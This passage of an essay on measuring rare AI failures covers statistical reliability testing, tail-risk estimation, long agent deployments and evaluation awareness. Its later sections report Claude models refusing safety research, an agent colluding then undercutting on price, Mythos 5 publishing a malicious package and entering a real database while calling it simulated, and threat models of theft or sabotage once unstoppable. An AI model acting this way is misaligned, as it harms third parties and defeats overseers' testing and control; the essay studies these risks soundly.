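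An overseer might instead want 95% confidence that the chance of any catastrophe in a billion conversations is below 1%. The catastrophe rate would then have to be below one in 100 billion conversations, and by the rule of three, showing this takes 300 billion runs without a catastrophe. Compute equal to that used for the billion conversations would provide only a billion runs, 1/300 of the number needed.

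### What aircraft software taught engineers

Engineers met the same problem when computers began to fly aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed only a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, one copy would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

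Butler and Finelli thought that cost would rarely allow more than ten copies, because each was an expensive machine. An AI company can run far more. If it expects to serve a billion conversations, it can afford thirty million test conversations. But catastrophes matter even at rates so low that the company again could not afford enough runs to test for them.

Repairing faults as they appear does not solve the problem. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which one program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% as programmers removed bugs. They extended the trend to the failure rate a flight system would need, and estimated that the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs and that finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

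Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so each later fault takes longer to find and repairing it improves the program less. In data they cite from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and they saw no way to become confident that it had not except to run the program for a long time again. This problem is probably worse for a language model, because retraining it to remove one failure can change its answers to unrelated requests. The old version's failure-free runs are then weaker evidence about the new version.

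The requirement for aircraft, one failure per billion hours, was not excessive. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with that failure rate would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. They concluded that no existing method could show that complex software met this standard, even if engineers combined testing with other evidence.

Engineers therefore rely on more than testing. They can have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote, but Butler and Finelli argue that no one can assume the versions will fail independently. Suppliers may also have to present a structured case that draws on the system's design and analysis as well as test results. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the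 most critical software while acknowledging that such testing can hardly demonstrate extreme reliability.

Another approach, *design for validation*, is to build the system so that its reliability does not depend directly on quantities that no one can measure accurately. Similarly, if an agent cannot change the customer database, its developer doesn't need to know how often it would try.

### Making the failure more common

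When the rate does matter, an overseer with the weights may be able to estimate it with far fewer runs. The best method depends on why the behaviour is rare. A rate of one in 10 million could mean that every conversation carries the same tiny risk of an unlucky series of random draws, or that one conversation in 10 million contains a phrase that makes the model fail every time. Simple counting works equally well in both cases, but most of the faster methods do not.

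Importance sampling suits failures that come from unlucky draws. The overseer alters the model so that it fails more often, runs the altered model and corrects for the alteration. Let $P(y)$ be the original model's probability of producing the output $y$, and $Q(y)$ the altered model's. The estimate from $N$ runs of the altered model is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{P(y_i)}{Q(y_i)}\,F(y_i)$$

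where $F(y_i)$ is 1 if the output is a failure and 0 if it is not. Suppose the altered model fails in 10% of runs, and every failing output is a million times as likely as before. A thousand runs then yield about 100 failures, each with a weight of one millionth, and the estimate is one in 10 million. Seeing 100 failures in the original model would take a billion runs.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) altered models by adding a vector to their activations. They found the vector by subtracting a model's average activations on safe examples from its average on unsafe ones. They could keep the correction weights from varying too much by mixing the altered model's probabilities with the original's, or by letting the altered model write only the first few tokens.

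In one study, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it answered each once at temperature zero. When the model answered each request 10,000 times, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Importance sampling matched the rates measured from those 10,000 answers with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate a rate of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

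The rates depended heavily on wording. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 was about one in a million, but it was 19% for the worst of 25 rewordings. The low figure is much less certain than the high one, because 10,000 ordinary samples cannot confirm a rate of one in a million. An overseer who carefully measured the rate for the original request would have badly underestimated the risk from users who phrased it differently.

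In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) retrain a copy of the model to fail. They reward the copy for behaviour that makes failure more likely, because failures themselves are too rare to train on at first. If the failure is an agent gaining extra permissions and then deleting data, they could reward it for writing a delete command. A penalty keeps the copy from drifting too far from the original, and the training program adjusts the penalty when the weights become unstable.

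They tested the method on GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma 2 with 2.6 billion weights, using more than 300 events whose true rates they could establish independently. For one family of events with rates between one in 10 million and one in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, counting the computation used for training. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, 95% of estimates for events rarer than one in 10 million were within a factor of about 16 of the true rate, on average. That is precise enough to tell one in 10 million from one in 10 billion, but not from one in 50 million.

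Importance sampling gives too low an estimate when the altered model misses some of the ways the original fails. Suppose 99% of the original's failures involve a faulty clean-up script and 1% involve a delete command, but the altered model fails only by writing the command. The estimate will then be about one in a billion, 100 times too low. The importance weights the overseer sees may all be similar, in which case the results would show no sign of the error. Yang and colleagues warn that stable weights in a sample cannot show that the altered model covers the paths missing from that sample.

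Long outputs make this harder, because the weight of an output is the product of the probability ratios for all its tokens. If the two models' probabilities differ by 1% at every token, always in the same direction, the weight changes by a factor of about 21,000 over 1,000 tokens. Angell and colleagues tested only single replies from models that do not reason before answering. These replies are much shorter than a coding agent's output.

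*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) generates many answers with the original model instead of an altered one. Partway through, the software shifts more of the sampling to the unfinished answers that look most likely to end in the rare event. If it continues one unfinished answer in ten copies, for example, each copy counts for a tenth as much. This should help most when a failure develops gradually. If a harmless-looking answer turns into a failure at a single token, the software cannot identify it beforehand.

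### Extrapolating from the worst inputs

An overseer who has tested 1,000 requests may want to know about the worst of 100,000. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the requests that came closest to producing a failure. Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate each request's elicitation probability $p$, which is the chance that the model's answer to it shows the behaviour.
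2. Convert each probability into a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to them, $\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b$, where $S(\psi)$ is the share of requests that score above $\psi$.
4. Extend the line to the point where $S(\psi) = 1/n$, which gives a forecast for the worst of $n$ requests.

Suppose the worst request in 100 has an elicitation probability of $10^{-6}$, and the worst in 1,000 has $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and if the line stays straight, it shrinks by a third again each time the number of requests grows tenfold. The forecast is then about 0.2% for the worst request in 10,000 and 1.7% for the worst in 100,000, although none of the tested requests had more than a 0.01% chance of producing the behaviour.

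Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, but only 72% were across all the sizes they tested. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very poor. The method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

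In most of these tests, the behaviour was producing one particular harmful sentence, and the researchers could compute its probability without sampling. In a smaller experiment, they drew 100 or 500 answers per request and searched them for a keyword. They correctly forecast whether the worst request would produce the keyword more than half the time in 75% of cases.

The forecast depends on the tail of the distribution continuing in the same way beyond the tested requests. Statistical theory gives some support for a straight line, but only far enough into the tail, and ten points may not show whether the test has reached that far. A hidden trigger breaks the pattern completely. If one request in 10 million contains a phrase that always makes the model fail, but parts of the phrase have no effect, the ten worst of 1,000 ordinary requests contain no information about it.

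The method also assumes that users will send the same mix of requests as the testers did. Jones and colleagues checked its forecasts only for deployments up to 1,000 times as large as the test. Going from a million test conversations to a billion real ones is also a factor of 1,000, but that forecast would involve much rarer requests than any they checked.

### Estimating from the model's internals

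*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies failures that come from rare inputs. Wu and Hilton ran small language models with one to four layers at temperature zero on random inputs, and asked how often a given token would be the model's top choice. They used about 4.3 billion runs to establish the true rates, which lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method they tested was limited to about 65,000 runs.

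Two of the methods used importance sampling on the inputs. They used gradients to find tokens that made the target output more likely, sampled those tokens more often, and reweighted the results to correct for this. Another method, quadratic logit decomposition, used the model's activations just before the output. It split each activation into two parts, one along a direction related to the target token. It then combined every first part with every second part, which turned 65,000 activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counted how many would produce the token.

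Importance sampling gave the best results, but it has to find inputs that cause the failure. Wu and Hilton give an example where this search fails, a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. The hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that no one can feasibly find an input with a chosen output. Treating the hash as random still gives an estimate of one in $2^{256}$ for the probability of a particular 256-bit output.

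The method of recombining activations needs no such search, but it assumes that the two parts are independent. If one part is large only when the other is small, recombining them creates activations in which both are large, which no real input produces. In a retest on the same models, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found that this method tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. Importance sampling often found no triggering input for those tokens and gave an estimate of zero, which is usually a more dangerous mistake for an overseer than an overestimate.

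Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with typical activations, keeps those that come closest to producing the target token, varies them and repeats with a higher threshold. If 20% pass at each of ten stages, the estimated rate is $0.2^{10}$, or about one in 10 million. The method was often more accurate than recombining activations, but its estimates depend on the distribution the researchers assume for the activations. They chose one with heavier tails than a bell curve, which worked much better when they tuned the method. They traced some severe underestimates to assumed tails that still did not match the real ones.

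The Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did their work, has since tried to avoid sampling altogether. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied simple networks with random weights. Their program starts with a mathematical description of the inputs, including their averages and how they vary together. It then uses the weights to calculate how this description changes at each layer, through to the output.

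In networks with four hidden layers, the program used about as much computing as 5,695 ordinary runs. Sampling with that many runs is less accurate than guessing a probability of zero for events rarer than one in 5,695. The program's error was under 30% even for events 100 times rarer, about one in 570,000. Its advantage over sampling shrank in deeper networks of the same width, and its most detailed versions did worse than sampling at eight hidden layers.

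If this approach worked on language models, it might reveal the risk from a trigger that no one could find by searching. So far, it has good guarantees only for untrained networks whose inputs follow a known formula, which users' requests do not. Training also gives the weights a structure that the calculation does not account for. The researchers think handling trained networks will probably require a record of how training produced the weights. A company can keep this record, but the finished weights do not contain it.

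## Long deployments: memory, drift and changing conditions

An overseer can run a million test conversations side by side because each one starts afresh. But when an agent runs a shop for a year, its later inputs depend on its earlier actions. In November it works from notes it wrote in March, with suppliers it chose in January and customers who remember how it treated them. Running 365 separate one-day tests is therefore not equivalent to testing the agent for a year.

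### What builds up during a run

A year of work does not fit into a model's context window, so the harness has to drop or shorten old material. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) had AI models run online shops for a simulated year. Whenever an agent's context reached 120,000 tokens, the harness deleted the oldest exchanges to free about 60,000. This happened about 17 times in an average run. The agent could keep up to 20 notes outside the context, and it lost any deleted information it had not recorded there.

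Agents that run real businesses forget things too. In April 2026 Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by letting them run businesses, put an agent called Mona in charge of a café in Stockholm. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suspected that Mona forgot old orders once they left its context window. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna, an AI store manager in San Francisco, dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after being reminded of a policy that Luna itself had written.

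Notes that survive can become less accurate. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes semantic drift, in which repeated summarising moves an agent's stored knowledge away from the facts, and procedural drift, in which the agent repeats a clumsy workaround until it becomes a habit. If a detail has a 95% chance of surviving each summary, it has only about a 21% chance of surviving 30 summaries.

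### How two copies come to face different situations

Suppose two copies of one model open identical shops. On the first day, each must choose a supplier. The model gives the token "North" a probability of 51% and "South" 49%, and the sampler draws a different one for each copy.

| Day | Copy that drew "North" | Copy that drew "South" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Orders from North | Orders from South |
| 9 | Receives the goods on time and notes that North is reliable | Receives the goods late and notes that it should always keep spare stock |
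| 60 | Gets a discount as a regular customer | Has spent most of its cash on spare stock |
| 100 | Considers opening a second shop | Considers delaying customers' refunds |

The first copy never runs short of cash, so an overseer cannot learn from it whether the model delays refunds when cash is short.

The average over many runs may be stable all the same. Suppose that 20% of the copies that draw "South" eventually delay refunds, but only 1% of those that draw "North". The overall rate is then

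$$0.49 \times 20\% + 0.51 \times 1\% \approx 10.3\%$$

and a thousand runs will usually give an estimate within two percentage points of it. That is a good forecast for a company that opens thousands of unconnected shops. It is a poor description of any one shop after the first day, when the risk is either 20% or 1%. The average is also less dependable if the shops are connected. If they all buy from one supplier and it goes out of business, they will all run out of stock together.

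*Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of divergence among 13 copies of an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7. Each copy spent 30 hours on its own simulated island, with blocks to move around and no assigned task. Every hour the software reset the island and cleared the agent's context, leaving only the files the agent had written. Many activities recurred across the runs, such as building towers and laying out patterns. Twelve of the agents wrote down how to jump onto a raised platform. The thirteenth never did, and it never got onto a platform. It spent 25 sessions in a row laying out figures on the ground, including a butterfly and a sailboat.

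Groups of agents can be more predictable than their members. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five simulated towns, each with ten agents, for 15 days. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth used a mixture of all four. The agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 all survived and committed no crimes. Those based on Gemini 3 Flash also survived but committed crimes throughout, while those based on Grok 4.1 Fast all died within four days. Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and report that the broad pattern held across runs, although the numbers varied. Their charts show one representative run of each town, so it is hard to judge how much the numbers varied.

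### The same year, five times over

*E-Commerce Bench* shows the variation more clearly because the market was the same in every run. Simulated customers followed a fixed formula, and fixed rules set the suppliers' prices and decisions. Only the wording of the suppliers' messages varied, since another AI model wrote them. Differences between one model's runs therefore came from chance variation in its own output and from its reactions to that wording.

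Those differences were large. Fan and colleagues gave 18 models ¥100,000 each and ran each model five times through a simulated year. Qwen3.7-Max finished one run with ¥6,290 and another with ¥358,790. GPT-5.5 had the third-highest average, ¥702,000, but went bankrupt in two of its five runs, both times on day 17, before it had received any revenue. Ten of the 90 runs ended in bankruptcy.

Some of the variation came from choices that an agent made once and kept. In 72 of the 88 runs with any sales, the agent sent at least 98% of its parcels at a single speed. Yet for nine of the models, the share of fast deliveries differed by more than 30 percentage points between runs. The choice of speed seems to have been largely a matter of chance, but it usually lasted all year.

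Five runs are too few to pin down an average when results vary this much. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes another simulated year of business that also reports the average of five runs per model. GPT-5.5's results in *E-Commerce Bench* had a standard deviation of ¥689,000, so the standard error of its average was

$$\frac{689{,}000}{\sqrt{5}} \approx 308{,}000$$

or 44% of the average itself. Reducing this to 10% would take about 96 simulated years.

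Other problems develop too slowly for a short test to reveal. Sixteen of the 18 models got worse deals from suppliers in the second half of the year than in the first. *MerchantBench* covers 48 year-long runs by eight models. Some agents gradually stopped acting or used their memory in ways that reinforced wrong assumptions. The best combination of model and software ended with 27.3% of the human participants' average net assets.

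Tests with real businesses avoid the errors of a simulation, but nobody can rerun them with the same customers. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that a shop Claude ran in the company's lunchroom that year lost money, partly because employees goaded it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. In the latest real test, which began on 30 November 2026, Andon Labs let three newer models, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, start five online businesses each, with $1,000 per business. All 15 had lost money after 77 hours, according to Faisal's *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (2026). Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales. Many new businesses lose money in their first three days, so the result is weak evidence about how these agents would do over a year.

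### Why a year of steps is slow to test

The time a run takes is the sum over its steps:

$$T = \sum_{t=1}^{n} (c_t + w_t)$$

Here $c_t$ is the time the model needs to compute step $t$, and $w_t$ is the time it then waits for the environment. A simulation can cut the waiting to almost nothing, but the model still needs the result of each step before it can compute the next. At 100 tokens a second, simulating a year takes about 51 hours for an agent that writes 50,000 tokens a day, and a full year for one that writes continuously. Adding chips of the same speed would allow more simulations to run in parallel without shortening any of them.

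Someone also has to supply a year of plausible events. Fan and colleagues assembled 6,886 products and 576 suppliers, with a calendar of ten market events and eight promotions. However detailed, such a year contains only events that its designers planned. The longest run took 3,599 turns, and the possible error from a simulated environment grows with every reply. Akkil and colleagues gave their simulated towns real news and weather, so nobody had to invent them. But a simulation that depends on live news cannot cover days that haven't happened yet.

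Ordinary chat may need much less simulation than long deployments do. In preliminary experiments on ChatGPT conversations, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns was not meaningfully better than simulating a single response. Most chatbot conversations are short, so a model's earlier decisions have little time to affect its later behaviour.

### Restarting from saved states

An overseer can save time by storing an agent's notes, files and surroundings at the end of each month. They can then run twelve one-month tests at once, or start a thousand copies from day 100. The software behind the island experiment can save and resume both the world and the agent. In the conference talk *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026) described how Andon Labs' records of real cafés, stores and radio stations could become repeatable tests.

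Let $s$ be the state of the shop and the agent's memory on day 100. The probability of some later behaviour $B$ is

$$P(B) = \sum_s P(s)\,P(B \mid s)$$

Restarting many copies from a saved state gives a good estimate of $P(B \mid s)$ for that state. It gives no information about $P(s)$, how often the model reaches that state, or about states that nobody saved. If the only saved shop had North as its supplier, the overseer would estimate the risk of delayed refunds at 1%, when the overall rate is 10.3%. States saved from an older model's run are also less informative about a new model, which might have avoided them or run into different problems. The overseer cannot restore the shop's employees and customers to their earlier state.

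Saved states are still useful for finding causes because the overseer can edit them, as UK AISI's investigators did with the summary of Mythos 5's attack. Cloos and colleagues edited the files of two agents that had stored what they learned in plain text, which an overseer could read. One agent had learned to make extra blocks by throwing a rock hard, and the researchers erased every mention of the technique from its files. Over five one-hour runs, the average number of towers it built fell from six to two, while its scores on three other tasks did not change significantly. The other agent had wrongly written that it could not reliably stack blocks by placing them. When the researchers deleted this belief, the agent built taller towers.

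### Variation within one deployment

A model's behaviour can change from week to week even when the company keeps the same model in service. Williams and colleagues tracked rates of misbehaviour in ChatGPT over four releases, leaving out weeks with unusually few conversations, and compared the variation within each release with the change from one release to the next. For the median kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more within a release than between neighbouring ones. Above the 75th percentile, it varied more between releases, so the largest changes came with new models.

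OpenAI changed system prompts and made other adjustments while the models were in use, so the variation does not show that a fixed policy drifted. People may also have used ChatGPT differently from week to week. For rare behaviour, chance adds more variation, because a week's sample may contain only one or two cases.

A forecast based on conversations from spring may be out of date by autumn, even for the same model. Williams and colleagues used conversations from a long period to cover seasonal changes, but later thought the most recent ones might have been better.

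### When the system changes after the test

If a company updates an agent's weights, it changes how the agent responds to inputs, so earlier test results apply to the new version only as far as the two versions behave alike. If the agent only adds to its notes, the weights still determine the same response to any given input, but the agent now receives inputs that nobody tested.

A test of a fresh copy can then underestimate or overestimate what an experienced agent can do. After 30 hours on the island, eight of Cloos and colleagues' 13 agents could build more than two five-block towers in an hour, compared with two of 13 fresh copies. But two experienced agents built towers no higher than four blocks, while every fresh copy built a taller one. Six agents also discovered that a block goes much higher if they throw it in the middle of a jump. The researchers who built the island had not known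 this was possible, so they could not have thought to test for it.

Talking to an agent may not reveal how far it has changed. *OpenLife* (2026) compared the writing of several persistent agents from April to June. The texts they wrote on their own initiative became measurably easier to tell apart, but their messages in conversation remained nearly indistinguishable.

Undoing a change may not undo its effects, because the agent keeps the notes it made in the meantime. *Layered Mutability* (2026) proposes a measure of what remains:

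$$H = \frac{\text{drift after the operator reverses the edit}}{\text{drift while the edit is in place}}$$

If an edit to an agent's instructions shifts its answers by ten points, and they are still six points from where they began after the operator reverses the edit, $H$ is 0.6. An agent's notes can also stay in use after the model that wrote them is replaced. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) describes an experiment in which, at session 30, the researchers replace the model that maintains an agent's memory but keep the stored memory. Many companies will do something similar whenever they upgrade a long-running agent, and the new model will start with notes it might have written differently.

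New tools and other agents change what can happen. In *Emergence World*, agents could write tools and vote to make them available to everyone. Earlier tests could not have included those tools. Akkil and colleagues also found that agents based on the same model behaved differently in the mixed town, where only three of the ten agents survived. In another simulation, three models ran competing vending machines for a year and could email one another. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). A test with a single vending machine could not have revealed the price-fixing or the undercutting.

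An old test still shows how the agent behaves in its starting state, which every new copy shares. Limits that other software enforces, such as a block on access to the company's bank account, also carry over. For most other questions, the overseer has to test again. Access to the weights makes this easier, because each week the overseer can copy the agent with its current notes and repeat the same tests on the copy.

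In a staged deployment, a company releases the system to a few users, measures how it behaves in real use, and extends the release if the results are good. Williams and colleagues made this kind of measurement when they checked their forecasts against real conversations, which for GPT-5.4 took place seven to 21 days after release. With long-running agents, a company could open ten shops in January and a thousand in April. The first ten would always be three months older, so problems from accumulated memory should tend to appear there first. Akkil and colleagues saw their towns diverge within a week and think early data might predict how a long run will end, although such signs are easier to recognise once the ending is known.

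But ten shops are a small sample. If none of them fails, the company can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 26%. The older shops also reach their third month in March and the newer ones in June, when customers may want different things. The company has to introduce model updates in stages too, because if every shop gets an update on the same day, the older shops give no advance warning about it. Because the shops have real customers, the company learns of a problem only after it has harmed someone, which may be acceptable if the harm is a late refund that the company can still pay.

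## Situations too costly or dangerous to recreate

A company can start an agent that runs shops on a small trial, because it can recover from most failures. It could not count on recovering from the failure of an agent that gets a real chance to seize a bank's reserves, advises a government at war, trades through a financial crisis or controls the laboratory that trains its successors. Some of these situations are too expensive to recreate, since a real financial crisis needs real banks and frightened depositors. Others are as dangerous to test as to face for real, because an agent that fails a test with a bank's real reserves has taken them.

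Suppose an agent with real access to the reserves would take them one time in 1,000. By the rule of three, an overseer who wants 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than one in 1,000 needs about 3,000 trials without a theft, but this agent would take the reserves about three times in that many trials.

The overseer can therefore run only imitations of such situations. These are easy to run with the weights, because the model receives all its input as tokens and anyone can write a context in which a war has begun. But a real war would also fill the newspapers, move prices and change what people write to the agent. If the agent can browse the web, the overseer has to invent all these effects or cut the connection, and the agent may detect either.

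### Carlsmith's argument

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes" in an essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. At some point, people will expose AI systems to options that could lead to a loss of human control, and will rely on the systems to reject them.
2. Nobody can test directly whether a system rejects such an option without taking the risk that it accepts.
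3. If it accepts and people lose control, they cannot correct the mistake and try again.
4. So good behaviour in dangerous situations has to carry over from training and testing in safe ones, and it has to do so the first time.

Premise 1 holds only where safety depends on what the system is inclined to do. A developer can avoid this dependence by removing the dangerous option, for example by giving an agent no way to change the customer database. This becomes harder as systems become more capable. Carlsmith notes that a superintelligent system might be dangerous to talk to if it were good enough at manipulation, or to run behind ordinary computer security if it were good enough at hacking. An overseer would also have fewer safe ways to test a system with these abilities.

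Carlsmith does not think the argument makes safety hopeless. You can be confident that your best friend would not kill you, even if they have never had the chance. Engineers landed people on the Moon at the first attempt. A system only needs to behave well in the dangerous situations it actually meets. Success in one of these is evidence about the next, although each new kind of danger means another first attempt.

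The problem is harder for AI than for friends or spacecraft. Overseers may misjudge what a system does even in a safe test, or see that it behaves badly but be unable to correct this through training. Testers cannot produce some harmless inputs, such as genuine proof that someone has cured cancer, and a task that takes months gives few examples to learn from. The system may also be working against the tests, and nobody understands its internal reasoning well enough to make up for these problems.

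However, Carlsmith points out that running the model lets overseers study its behaviour across a vast range of safe inputs, at computer speed, and watch how that behaviour changes during training. He expects that AI systems will soon undergo much more behavioural testing than the people we most need to trust. That testing would give an overseer an excellent account of how the model behaves in safe situations, but the overseer would still have to infer how it would behave in dangerous ones.

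### Raising the stakes gradually

One reply is to take smaller steps. The Moon landing came at the end of a series of missions. Apollo 8 orbited the Moon in December 1968, the crew of Apollo 10 flew a lander to within about 15 kilometres of the surface in May 1969, and Apollo 11 landed two months later. A bank could similarly let an agent control $100, then $1,000, and so on up to $10 billion, in eight tenfold steps that are each much like the last. If good behaviour has a 99% chance of continuing at each step, it has about a 92% chance of continuing through all eight.

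In its risk report, Anthropic similarly cites experience with earlier Claude models as one reason to think that a new one is unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects everything it does.

However, some changes are abrupt even when the sums grow smoothly. While the agent controls only $10,000, the bank can reverse its payments and switch it off. At some later step, the agent may control enough that nobody can stop it. An agent that steals only when it cannot be stopped will not steal at any earlier step, so nobody can predict the theft from its clean record. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment*, an account of tests for sabotage, acknowledges that its method might similarly miss a model that sabotages research only when confident of success.

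This can happen even if the agent isn't scheming. Suppose a model has learned to refer hard decisions to its operator, and a war cuts it off from every operator it has had. In all the earlier steps, it had someone to ask. The model can also change between steps. Anthropic says one limitation of its assessment is that a model's abilities and inclinations might change suddenly with scale. Raising the stakes slowly is a good way to find faults that grow with the stakes, such as carelessness with large payments, but it offers much less protection against behaviour that changes only once a threshold is crossed.

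### Tests that a model can recognise

Engineers can test a new bridge by parking lorries full of sand on it, because the test load only has to match the weight of real traffic. A model's response, however, can depend on anything in its context, including clues that the situation is a test. A model's ability or tendency to recognise that it is being tested is called evaluation awareness, and it may change the model's behaviour.

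The clues that a situation is a test are often obvious. In OpenAI's study of replayed ChatGPT conversations, Williams and colleagues found that a model classified its input as a test between 98.9% and 100% of the time for traditional tests, and about 5% of the time for both real and replayed conversations.

These figures show that models can tell the difference, but not whether they act on it. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, and misbehaves in a share $m$ of the conversations it takes to be real. Its true rate of misbehaviour is $0.95m$, and replay would measure this correctly. A traditional test that the model recognises 98.9% of the time would give a rate of $0.011m$, about 86 times too low, and a test that it always recognises would give zero.

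Replay cannot recreate an extraordinary situation, though, because its histories come from ordinary use, and none of them includes an offer of a bank's reserves. The overseer could add such an offer to a real conversation, but the offer, the part that matters, would be invented.

Even a perfect imitation of this offer might make a model suspicious. Suppose developers stage the offer 10,000 times for every time it really occurs. A model that has this information and finds no flaw in the imitation should still put the chance that the offer is real at about one in 10,000. The test can still be valid, because the model would be just as suspicious of the real offer. If the two contexts are identical, the policy gives the same probabilities for the next action in both. The test misleads only if something in it makes the model more or less suspicious than it would be in the real situation. A model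 that becomes careful when it suspects a test will probably be careful with the real reserves too, but one that acts as if tests have no real consequences may take them.

### An imitation AI laboratory

UK AISI has simulated one of these situations, in which a model works as a coding assistant inside an AI company and could sabotage AI safety research. In a 2026 case study of four models, the models could not reliably distinguish the institute's simulated coding sessions from records of real use. The institute found no confirmed sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preliminary version of Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research, citing concerns about its direction or about taking part in their own training. Open refusals hinder the research, but researchers can see them and give the work to someone else.

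Despite the imitation, both of these Claude models could distinguish tests from deployment when the testers asked them. The preliminary Opus 4.5 raised the subject unprompted less often than Sonnet 4.5 did, so a model's silence is poor evidence that it hasn't noticed a test. Realistic files and tools may also do little to disguise an unusual request. UK AISI has since expanded the tests, which include tasks that adjust the behaviour and autonomy of hypothetical future models. A real model with a stake in the outcome might consider such a task important, or might suspect that a tester wrote it.

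### Real systems that Claude called simulated

In 2026, Claude models made the opposite mistake and treated the real internet as part of a test. The prompts for several hacking exercises stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic assessed these incidents in September.

Mythos 5 had to break into a fictional company. It read that one of the company's users regularly installed a Python package whose name was unregistered on PyPI, the public site that supplies most Python software. Mythos 5 decided to register the name and publish malicious code under it. It needed an email address to open an account, and at one stage it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. Anthropic thinks they all belonged to security companies that check new packages in isolation. One of the systems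 leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to get into the live database of the company that owned it.

Throughout the run, Mythos 5 wrote that its surroundings were simulated. To test whether it could have recognised that they were real, Anthropic showed each tool reply to a separate copy of the model, without the preceding history. The copies judged 79% of the replies to be signs of a real system. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly made that judgement only three times, in about 1% of its actions. In one of these cases, it noted that PyPI's protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet", but one action later it was fairly confident that the internet was simulated.

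Anthropic then edited the history at the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to the plan. When Anthropic added signs of a real system, the share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of replays, as often as before. It stopped uploading the package by the original route only when Anthropic added a flat statement that the host was on the public internet, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to upload the package instead.

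Instructions also became less effective as the task went on. When a reminder to stay within the exercise was the last thing in the context, Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90% of replays. When the reminder came three turns earlier, it stopped in 40%. An overseer who tests whether a model obeys a new instruction may therefore learn little about whether it will still obey after hours of work towards a goal.

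Other Claude models made different mistakes. An internal research model spent a long time checking whether its internet was real and concluded that it was on a replica of the whole internet. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed it was allowed to attack because the company had the same name as the fictional one.

In July, Anthropic said that the models appeared to attack real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. It withdrew this explanation in September, saying that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote. The new assessment attributes the attacks to recklessness and to reasoning biased towards continuing the task.

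In the UK incident, Järviniemi and colleagues found similar reasoning. Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer it was attacking was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, although many human programmers keep such files too. Sometimes it treated the date, 2026, as evidence that the environment was artificial, even though Anthropic had released the model in June of that year. The investigators identified 15 kinds of invalid argument about the maintainer, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

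They therefore advise testers to take harmful behaviour seriously even when a model has written that nothing around it is real. This seems right, because models also write this during real work. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure that it happens in 0.76% of the company's internal traffic, or about one case in 130. A model that does harm whenever it calls its surroundings simulated will therefore sometimes do real harm.

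### Why newer Claude models attacked less

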